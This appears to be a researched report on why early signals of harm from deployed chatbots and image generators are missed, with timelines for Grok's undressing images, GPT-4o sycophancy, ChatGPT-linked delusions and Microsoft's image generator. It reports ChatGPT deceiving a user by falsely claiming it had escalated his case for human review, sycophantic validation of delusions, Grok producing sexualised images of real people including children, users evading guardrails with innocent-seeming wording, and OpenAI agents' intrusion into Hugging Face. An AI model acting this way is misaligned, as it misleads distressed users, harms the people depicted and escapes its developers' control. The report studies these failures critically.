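# Why early signals of misuse in deployed AI systems are missed or discounted

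## What counts as an early misuse signal, and the steps from report to fix

Companies keep learning of harm from their chatbots and image generators after releasing them. The evidence comes from users, journalists, outside researchers and the companies' own monitoring software, sometimes months before a company changes anything. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders there received a series of puzzling emails from delighted ChatGPT users, who wrote that it understood them better than any human being had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a default model that validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed this history for The New York Times in *What OpenAI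 Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

The emails were an early signal, meaning a report, complaint, test result or automated flag that points to a harm before anyone has established its scale or cause. A flag is a mark that selects a conversation, image or account for review. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, recalled that the emails drew the company's attention to a behaviour it had not seen before. They did not show how many other users were in the same state, or whether a recent update was the cause. They pointed to a failure mode, which is a recurring way in which a system causes or permits harm. A single gushing answer is just a bad output, but a model has a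 failure mode if it tells user after user that their ideas are brilliant, whatever the ideas are.

Misuse ordinarily means using a system to harm someone or to break its rules. In May 2025, for example, anyone on X could reply "remove her clothes" to a woman's photo, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, would post an image of her in a bikini or lingerie, often directly under her own post. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported this for the news site 404 Media after a tip from Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat. The people who wrote to Altman were not misusing anything, but the term has to cover their cases too, because a company that defines misuse narrowly will also monitor narrowly. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations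 and child exploitation material. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

An early signal is a looser category than an "AI incident", the term regulators and archivists use. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, accepts alleged harms and near misses. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which mostly means harm that has already happened. A signal comes earlier than an incident under either definition, when nobody yet knows whether there is one to record.

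### The chain from harm to fix

A misuse signal can be lost at any of the many steps between the harm and the fix. After the harm occurs, someone has to notice it and report it. The developer then has to receive the report, sort it, assess it and decide what to do. Finally, the developer has to change something, and somebody has to check that the change worked.

The first steps mostly happen outside the company, and noticing a problem can be hard. A woman whose photo Grok had altered could often see the result in the replies to her own post, but a user whom ChatGPT was leading into a delusion saw nothing wrong, which is why the emails to Altman read like fan mail. Automated monitors detect only some problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of generative-AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A harm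 that develops in someone's mind over several weeks is presumably harder for a monitor to catch than a problem with a cloud service.

Once a signal reaches the company, someone triages it, which means sorting incoming reports and flags by urgency and deciding who will look at them. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for a single account. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, because the software can flag a worrying phrase regardless of the intent behind it. The reviewers can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a breach that warrants a ban, or escalate it, which means passing it to someone with the authority to change the product, restrict an account or inform an outside body. A limited subset of cases goes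 on to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Few people see any of this, and OpenAI has written that, under its long-term privacy roadmap, only serious misuse and critical risks may ever reach a small, vetted team of reviewers.

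Complaints about the product itself go instead to the teams that build it. At OpenAI in 2025, these included Model Behavior, a team responsible for ChatGPT's tone; the safety systems group under Johannes Heidecke; and the product organisation under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Such teams try to reproduce the fault and find its cause. Someone senior then decides whether to hold a release, withdraw it or leave it alone, and engineers carry out any change.

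The last step, checking, is easy to skip, but it matters because a lasting fix can come long after the first measure. The report-to-action lag runs from the first public report of a failure mode to the developer's first measure that reduces it. A lasting fix is a measure after which independent tests no longer reproduce the failure mode. Grok's developer did rather well on the report-to-action lag. Within the same month, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*, Grok was answering requests to undress women in photos with "I can't help with that." The developer did badly on the lasting fix. Some months later, Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* reported that Grok was being criticised for complying with the same kind of request again. By early January 2026, Fortune (2026) was collecting governments' reactions, including a complaint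 from the speaker of Poland's parliament that Grok was undressing "women, men and children". Musk then said that Grok had stopped making sexualised images of people without their consent. But Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that when a reporter at The Verge uploaded photos of himself and asked Grok to take the clothes off, it did so, free of charge.

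### A flaw in the product, or a danger in one user

The company has two internal routes because it receives two kinds of evidence. Some signals suggest a flaw in the product. Many reports then share one cause, and a single fix protects everyone. An outsider can often test the claim, as The Verge's reporter did. Wrongly dismissing one such report need not be a disaster, since another will probably follow, as long as someone is keeping count.

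Other signals suggest that a particular user is dangerous. The company must then decide about a single account, with nothing to reproduce in a test and perhaps no second report. OpenAI had banned the account of the person who later carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, but did not tell the police about it. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Altman's later apology to the town for this. A false alarm about a model delays an update, whereas one about a person may send police to the home of someone who was writing a thriller. OpenAI notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political or personal ways.

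Signals about a single account can be routine and very numerous. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Cases at that volume need a standing procedure, while a suspected product flaw needs something closer to an inquiry, with someone free to ask why several odd things are happening at once.

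In practice, the same report can point to a problem with the user and a problem with the model, and signals get missed as a result. The emails to Altman suggested a fault in the model only when read together, because each one alone seemed to come from an eccentric sender. If a user plans an attack with a chatbot's help, banning the account deals with the dangerous user, but the model may still give such help.

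### The tools developers use

Most automated flags come from classifiers, programs that score how likely text or an image is to belong to a category, such as threats or sexual content, and mark anything above a set threshold. Developers use them in layers. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers that screen users' messages and the model's answers during the conversation, slower and more thorough ones that re-examine flagged exchanges, and monitors that periodically search accumulated logs for patterns the fast classifiers cannot detect. Some of these systems block an answer, while others only mark it for a person to read.

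The remaining tools measure how a model behaves in general, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains most of them. It covers an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

Users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI treats the ratings as a measure of quality, and for this update it also used them as a reward in training. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, though users as a group can favour the more agreeable answer.

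In an A/B test, some users get a new version, and the developer compares their ratings and habits with other users'. Before the test, the model goes through offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and expert testing, in which experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge how it comes across. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks".

Developers have two tools for repair. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, which can be changed without retraining the model. OpenAI rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night, two days after the update had reached all users. The other is a rollback, which puts an earlier version of the model back into service. OpenAI began one on Monday, and it took about 24 hours. But a rollback also brings back any flaws in the earlier version, and this one restored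 the March release, which Altman had publicly counted among the versions that were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Judging a missed signal fairly

Anyone who reads about these cases already knows how they ended, and people who know an outcome overrate how predictable it was, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. For example, OpenAI wrote in its account of the April update that, "looking back", its expert testers' doubts had been "hinting at something important". At the time, some testers only felt that the model was slightly off, while the offline evaluations looked good and the users in the A/B test liked it. According to Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI research, a developer has on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release,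 weird models are common, and testers can find it very hard to say just what is wrong with one.

Hindsight does not excuse everything, though, because sycophancy was already a known risk. OpenAI had listed it as a behaviour for ChatGPT to avoid, and its competitor Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI states that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but they give different impressions of what the company knew.

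Selection is the second distortion, and probably the harder one to correct. Reports that came to nothing leave no public trace, so the warnings people know about are almost all ones that preceded a disaster. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Police referrals also lack context. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the more than 200 referrals it made that quarter. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether 200 is a lot, or how many of those users would ever have hurt anybody.

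Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that public databases built from news stories catch only a fraction of AI harms and favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English. These databases therefore leave out quiet harms as well as false alarms. A raw count also depends on how readily people report harm, how many people use the system and how often it does harm per use. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the twelve were individual cases, so nearly all of those conversations must come from the other six, which were safety tests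 and composite stories, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The rise from two entries to twelve is therefore very weak evidence that chatbots became more dangerous.

Judging a missed signal fairly therefore means asking what the people who held it knew at the time, how many similar signals they had, and what the downsides of acting would have been. The case against Grok's developer is the strongest, because the images were public, anyone could confirm the report in a minute, and users would have lost little of legitimate value if Grok had refused to undress strangers. The April update is a more mixed case. The warning was vague and models that feel odd are common, but a closer look would only have delayed the release. The Tumbler Ridge account is the hardest to judge from outside. The judgement depends on how many other accounts looked just as alarming to OpenAI's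 reviewers that June, because telling the police about this one would have meant, by the same standard, telling them about all the others.

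## How long developers have taken to act

In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had become xAI's parent company that February, over the sexual images Grok had made of real people. The company answered that when people found ways to misuse its image tool earlier in the year, "we acted promptly to tighten its protections". Accounts of the delay differ mainly in when they start counting. Harrison Dupré (2026), who reported the reply for the news site Futurism in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, put the delay at weeks. It was more than eight months if counted from the first news report that Grok was undressing women.

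### Four dates on the clock

Timing a case properly requires four dates: the first public report, when someone outside the company publishes evidence of the failure mode; the first acknowledgement, when the developer says it knows about the problem; the first mitigation, which ends the report-to-action lag; and the lasting fix.

The first signal, the first mitigation and the lasting fix are all hard to date. Companies often know of a problem before the public does, as OpenAI did when the delighted emails reached Altman in March 2025, and measuring the lag from publication leaves that time out. A first mitigation can be as small as refusing a single phrase, provided that fewer people get what they ask for as a result. A lasting fix is always provisional, because testers try only some wordings and a later release can undo it. While the failure mode persists, the time elapsed is only a minimum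 for the lag.

How long a developer took to act also depends on how broadly one describes the failure. If Grok's fault in May 2025 was obeying the words "remove her clothes", xAI fixed it that month, and the trouble in December was a new problem to be timed separately. But if the fault was that Grok would undress a stranger in a photo on request, the May change was only a partial fix, and the time xAI took to act includes the months that followed. The broader description seems better, since the woman in the photo suffers the same harm whatever words the user typed. Developers will naturally prefer the narrower one, because it makes their response look faster.

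### The first warnings, May to August 2025

The most detailed official history of the case is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. The commissioner distinguishes three ways of reaching Grok: a chatbot inside X, a separate app and website, and the @Grok account, which replies publicly to users who address it in a public thread. The @Grok account began generating images in March 2025 and editing them about a month later.

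Maiberg's article in 404 Media appeared on 6 May, so the first public report came within weeks of the feature. By then xAI had limited what Grok would do, but the limits still allowed the abuse. According to Newcombe, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect*, Grok rejected requests for full nudity but would put a woman in lingerie, and dozens of users seemed to be asking for such images.

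Grok then began to refuse the reported request. It is unclear how much else xAI changed. *How X users are exploiting Grok AI's prompt to undress women*, by the West African fact-checking organisation Dubawa, collected several other wordings that worked, including requests to remove only a dress or a top, though some of these requests may predate the refusal. One of the altered images was still public on 24 May, 18 days after the article, and had 121,700 views.

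In July, xAI gave Grok a new image model, Grok Imagine, which better preserved a person's face in an edited picture. In early August, xAI added video, with a "Spicy" option that could produce nudity. A reporter at The Verge tried it on 5 August and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

On 14 August, fifteen organisations, including the Consumer Federation of America and the AI watchdog The Midas Project, signed a joint letter about the tool. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) reports that in tests three days earlier the Spicy option was unavailable for real photos that users uploaded. The signatories called this limit "a small moderation choice" that xAI could reverse at any moment, and predicted "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" if it did.

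The letter's prediction was good, but its date is an awkward starting point for measuring how long xAI took to act. It was addressed to the US Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and federal prosecutors, not to xAI. It concerned a separate app and warned about what the product could become, without mentioning that the @Grok account had been altering real photos in public three months before. In Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026), three experts nevertheless said that the company had ignored warnings of this kind from civil society and child safety groups. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said the groups had described "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

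### Release and surge, December 2025

On 23 and 24 December, xAI released an "Edit Image" button on pictures across X, including pictures other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where Grok edited the picture, and they could then post the result on X. The person who had posted the original did not have to agree to the edit or know about it.

The abuse seems to have been growing slightly before the release. Harrison Dupré's timeline, *Live Coverage*, cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that between 20 and 22 December more users were getting Grok to produce images of scantily clad people and then make the clothes transparent. The trend grew rapidly from 28 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest surged on 31 December, after Musk shared a Grok picture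 of himself in a bikini. Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many.

X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they became aware of the problem and began investigating on 28 December. They blamed "adversarial users" who got past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Some users surely did that, but many others asked directly. On 2 January, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok around midday and counted 102 attempts to put someone in a photo into a bikini, most of them aimed at young women. The requests it quotes are bluntly worded. Grok complied fully with at least 21 of the 102 and partly with seven more. Digital Camera World noted that requests like the one from May were working again.

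It is hard to date xAI's first acknowledgement of the problem. According to the commissioner's chronology, the @Grok account apologised on 28 December for a sexualised image of two young girls. But a chatbot writes that account's posts, so the apology does not show that anyone at xAI knew of the problem. The earliest reply from an identifiable person at the company came on 1 January, when an employee answered a complaint on X, thanked the user for flagging the problem and wrote that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. This committed xAI to very little. The company's statement to Reuters about sexualised images of children was "Legacy Media Lies", and on 2 January Musk responded to the trend with laughing emojis. The next day he wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it.

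Outsiders acted faster than the company. By 2 January, French ministers had reported X to prosecutors, and India's IT ministry had given it 72 hours to explain its countermeasures. On 5 January the Consumer Federation of America renewed its complaint. Winters (2026), its director of AI and privacy, pointed out in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* that in August the app had still made it somewhat harder to use real photos, whereas the company was now letting a bot undress people on command in a public feed. Ofcom, the British media regulator, also contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

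### The paywall and the block

X's first substantial measure was to limit Grok's image-making on the platform to paying users. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January, and Harrison Dupré's timeline to 9 January. The number of images fell sharply. The measure was strange, though, because it left the capability in place and charged for it. Grok's website also kept producing graphic images for free, according to WIRED reporting cited in the timeline.

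On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the @Grok account from editing images of real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis" anywhere in the world. It also promised to block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. The next day, journalists at WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge reported that the separate Grok app and website were still making photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the public @Grok account was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still editing people into leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

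The block more or less worked where it applied. Nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, published in February 2026. Grok's public account had stopped posting sexualised images in large numbers, but the chatbot still produced them even after the reporters warned it that the people shown did not consent, were vulnerable or would be humiliated. X had closed the most visible of the three routes. Stopping public posts spares many people a great deal of humiliation, but it also makes it much harder for outsiders to count the images still produced in private.

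### How many images the delay allowed

Three teams estimated the volume, and they measured different things. The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's output for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour.

Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, gave The New York Times a count of the images Grok had posted. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find pictures containing women and the other to detect whether they were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women. At that rate, the 4.4 million images Grok posted over nine days would include 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or roughly 8,300 an hour.

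The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applied to about 4.6 million images, that share gives just over three million sexualised images, or about 11,400 an hour. The Center's estimate is the highest partly because it includes men and children and counts anyone in underwear or swimwear.

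The three hourly rates are within a factor of two of one another, which is close for such different methods. They are not counts of victims, because the definitions include pictures whether or not the person shown consented. Musk's own bikini picture, for example, would count toward the Center's total.

The estimate for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the ages of the people pictured are also uncertain. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, studied more than 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and judged that 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center's figure was 0.5%, and different age cut-offs may explain some of the gap.

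AI Forensics also provides the best evidence of the paywall's effect. In its first sample, more than half of the images showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, when the paywall was in place and the block was only just being introduced, the share was close to 10%. A crude measure introduced in early January therefore had a large effect. At the Times's average rate of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, roughly a million were produced in the week between the employee's reply and the paywall. Measuring the delay in days hides this, because it gives days with few such images the same weight as days with many.

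User complaints would have given a very different impression of the scale. X told the Canadian commissioner that, by 6 March, it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce such a figure for the separate app and website.

### What regulators and testers have found since

Canada's privacy commissioner found on 11 June 2026 that X and xAI had broken the law because they had no valid consent from the people shown in Grok's sexualized deepfakes. The companies argued that users bear the primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner replied that the companies had built Grok, hosted it and made it available commercially. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) states that the tool launched "without proper safeguards". In the full report, the commissioner credited the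 companies with adding new layers of protection but found that they had not shown these to be effective, and so listed the matter as not resolved. The commissioner recommended suspending Grok on X until comprehensive safeguards were in place. The companies rejected the findings, and the commissioner cannot compel them to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

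A day later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported on a WIRED investigation. Hosted images are weaker evidence than images produced in a test, because Grok's site hides timestamps and some of the pictures could be older than the safeguards. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist, told the outlet that xAI had made some changes but still fell short of other mainstream tools.

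The European and British cases were still open late in the year. The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The evidence in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) indicates that it hadn't. None of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Act assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". The Commission had not yet reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December 2026.

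Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), as updated in October, records that the regulator had narrowed its case to illegal content and had not yet issued even a provisional notice against X. During its work, Ofcom had also noticed that unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography under certain conditions. X changed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. The company could evidently act quickly on a specific fault when a regulator with the power to fine it asked.

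### The lag under each definition

Under the strict definition, the report-to-action lag in the Grok case was at most 25 days, since Maiberg's article appeared on 6 May and Grok was refusing the request by the end of the month. That was reasonably quick, but the refusal did not last. The first acknowledgement from an identifiable employee came 240 days after the article.

The table below shows the time from four possible starting points to the two measures of January 2026, excluding the May patch. The last column counts to the day the Canadian commissioner declared the matter unresolved, so it gives the minimum time to a lasting fix.

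| Start of the clock | To the paywall (8 January 2026) | To the block (14 January 2026) | To a lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media's article, 6 May 2025 | 247 days | 253 days | at least 401 days |
| Joint letter to regulators, 14 August 2025 | 147 days | 153 days | at least 301 days |
| "Edit Image" release, 24 December 2025 | 15 days | 21 days | at least 169 days |
| Day the companies say they became aware, 28 December 2025 | 11 days | 17 days | at least 165 days |

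One objection to the last column is that the commissioner found that the companies had not proved their safeguards effective, which is different from finding that the safeguards had failed a test. If the standard is a test in which Grok produced new images, the interval ends with the Reuters experiment in February, about nine months after the 404 Media article.

The choice of row matters more. SpaceX's "promptly" fits only the last two rows. There is some support for using them, since the button was new and the company had responded to the earlier complaint. Eleven days is also not absurdly long for a large company to find and restrict a misused feature, especially over a holiday. But starting the count that late treats the problem as a surprise when xAI had already had to patch it once. It also lets the developer set the start date by saying when it became aware of the problem. The first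 row better measures how long people were exposed to a known failure mode, while the last two measure how the companies handled an emergency. They still handled the emergency poorly, because a paywall is quick to introduce and they waited through the worst week before adding one.

### Dates from other cases

The table below lists six other cases for comparison with Grok. It measures response times from the earliest well-documented signal, even a private one. It marks cases that began before 2025 as history because the products and the companies' procedures have changed a good deal since then.

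| Case | Early signal | First measure | Later measure | Signal to first measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, Microsoft (history) | November 2022: a user complains of hostile replies on Microsoft's support forum | February 2023: Microsoft caps the length of chats | Microsoft adjusts the caps over the following weeks | about 3 months |
| Microsoft's image generator (history) | December 2023: an employee, Shane Jones, reports harmful images internally | March 2024: Microsoft blocks several prompts | none dated here | about 3 months |
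| Character.AI and minors (history at the start) | October 2024: a mother sues over her son's suicide | October 2024: the company announces new safety features | November 2025: it ends open-ended chats for under-18s | under a month |
| Delusional conversations with GPT-4o | March 2025: users' emails reach OpenAI's leaders | August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5 | none dated here | about 5 months |
| GPT-4o update | 25–27 April 2025: users complain of flattery | 27 April 2025: OpenAI rewrites the system prompt | 28 April 2025: it begins the rollback | about 2 days |
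| Meta's chatbots and minors | April 2025: The Wall Street Journal reports sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors | April 2025: Meta restricts such role-play on those accounts | January 2026: it announces a pause in teenagers' access to AI characters | under a month |
| Grok's undressing images | 6 May 2025: 404 Media reports them | May 2025: Grok refuses the reported phrase | January 2026: paywall, then block | under a month |

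Most of the entries would change if the delays were measured differently. Counting from Jones's public letter at the end of January 2024 would cut Microsoft's delay from three months to little more than one. The Character.AI row counts from a lawsuit, but the boy had died that February, so the harm was already at least eight months old. For the delusional conversations, the table uses August as the date of the first measure. The April rollback could arguably count instead, since it made ChatGPT less flattering, but it only restored the version from March, the month of the emails.

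Private signals are the hardest to put a date on, because outsiders learn of them only when the company or an employee discloses them. In 2026, for instance, OpenAI admitted that early signals of its own agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, could have prompted an earlier response.

Seven cases are too few to give a useful average. All of them became news, so the table leaves out problems that a developer noticed and fixed quietly within a day, which probably makes developers look slower than they are. It also leaves out failures that nobody has yet reported or fixed, which has the opposite effect. The table cannot show that publicity makes companies act. A news story, lawsuit or public outcry preceded a measure in every case, but a case without such publicity would have been unlikely to come to light and be included.

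These cases show that a developer can change a model used by hundreds of millions of people within two days of the first complaints, so engineering alone does not explain a delay of months. A fast first measure also does not guarantee that a case will end quickly. Character.AI, Meta and xAI all acted within a month of the signal in the table, and all three were imposing much broader restrictions eight to thirteen months later.

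## Why reports do not reach people who can act

When users complained in April 2025 that ChatGPT had become too flattering, OpenAI responded within two days. Those complaints were public and hard to miss. A month later, a user wrote to OpenAI's support desk about a far more dangerous form of the same tendency and received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. Companies can lose a report like this before anyone has judged how serious it is. It may arrive somewhere that nobody with authority over the product looks, or it may concern a harm for which the company's monitoring has no category, so the cases are not flagged or counted.

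### Public posts and private chats

The images in which Grok digitally undressed people were public, so Reuters could count the requests for them without xAI's help. Only the user and the company have the record of a private chat.

Grok has also caused problems in private use, where signs of these problems spread much more slowly. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, carries the story of a man named Jim who had a psychotic episode linked to his use of Grok. He spent weeks wondering whether it was a freak event connected with his own troubled history. Then he spoke on the phone to Brisson, the founder of a support group, who knew of hundreds of other people with similar experiences of various chatbots.

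Researchers also depend on people coming forward. Moore et al. (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, many of whom came to the study through a support group. Such logs can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong, but not how often this happens, because they leave out people who never noticed the problem or did not want strangers reading their chats. Outside counts of such cases vary widely because each mostly reflects how many people came forward and to whom. In October 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) cited researchers' estimate of at least 17 reported cases. By the following month, the New York Times had found nearly 50.

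### Allan Brooks's attempts to report his case

Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, had no history of mental illness when he asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. The conversation moved on to his own ideas about numbers, which ChatGPT called revolutionary. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in his lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that he used ChatGPT for more than 300 hours over 21 days, that he asked it more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and that it reassured him every time. He came to believe that his theory could break the encryption that protects payments, and he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. He stopped believing this with help from Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that the discoveries were true at close to zero.

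Brooks then tried to report what had happened, first by asking ChatGPT to do it. The chatbot replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI immediately. When he doubted this, it claimed that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had raised another manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident."

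ChatGPT had invented all of this. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole exchange with Brooks's permission. Although he knew how the company's systems worked, he found the messages so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not, Nolan reports.

A false promise of escalation does more damage than a refusal, because a user who believes that a safety team is reading the conversation has a reason to wait. If they knew the chatbot could not pass on the complaint, they would look for another way to report the problem. Adler mentions another distressed user, who had believed ChatGPT was delivering his messages to OpenAI's executives and who died that April after provoking a confrontation with the police.

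Brooks promptly emailed OpenAI's support desk, offered full transcripts, and wrote that he feared others might come to harm before they got away. The blog post *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reproduces much of Adler's account of the replies. After some automated screening messages, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. Brooks answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. He then received a generic message about hallucinations (false statements that chatbots make) that encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down.

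That advice would have reduced a detailed report, with evidence attached, to one piece of feedback among a very large number. The support desk may have been matching messages to standard answers, and it presumably had one for complaints about ChatGPT's personality. According to the complaint, an agent eventually wrote that the case went beyond ordinary errors and revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards", so at least one person at the company had understood him. But support staff do not control the model, and by Adler's account they did not escalate the case to Trust & Safety.

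OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress, for example by encouraging breaks in long sessions. This reply answers the complaint about the model but does not explain why the support desk handled the report as it did.

Going through lawyers is a slower but more reliable way to reach people who can act. On 6 November 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven suits against OpenAI, including Brooks's. In April 2026, a stalking victim sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her stalker's delusions and helped him write the documents he used to harass her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, OpenAI said after the filing that it had identified and suspended the relevant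 accounts.

### What OpenAI's own classifiers marked

Adler also tested whether OpenAI could have noticed the problem without a report from Brooks. Earlier in 2025, the company had developed classifiers in research with MIT and published them for anyone to use. The classifiers score a chatbot's replies for behaviors that can reinforce a delusion. Adler ran them on ChatGPT's side of the transcript. In one conversation of more than 200 replies, they flagged 90.9% for affirming that the user was unique, 85.9% for unwavering agreement, 83.2% for over-validation and 81.8% for constant positivity.

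These percentages describe a single conversation, and Adler noted that the rates varied between conversations. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* presents two of them as if they covered all of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. A cheerful chat about a birthday cake might also score high for constant positivity, and without rates for ordinary chats, nobody can tell whether the classifiers would have distinguished Brooks from millions of contented users.

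The test shows that OpenAI had a way to measure this behaviour. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore is more cautious, writing that OpenAI was apparently not using the classifiers, or at least had not said that it was.

### Shane Jones's reports inside Microsoft

Even employees, who might seem better placed than customers, can struggle to reach the right person. Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, spent three months trying. His letter to the company's board, Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, gives a detailed account, though only from his side.

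In early December 2023 Jones found a way around some of the guardrails in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. On 14 December, with the flaw still unfixed, he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would email its reasons. Jones deleted the letter, but he writes that he never received the reasons.

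Jones kept testing and found a second kind of problem that took no trick to produce. The prompt "car accident" could produce a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. He sent several reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, through an email address that forwarded to five employees. Senders got no tracking number or promised response time. When Jones met a senior leader responsible for Copilot Designer, he learned that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

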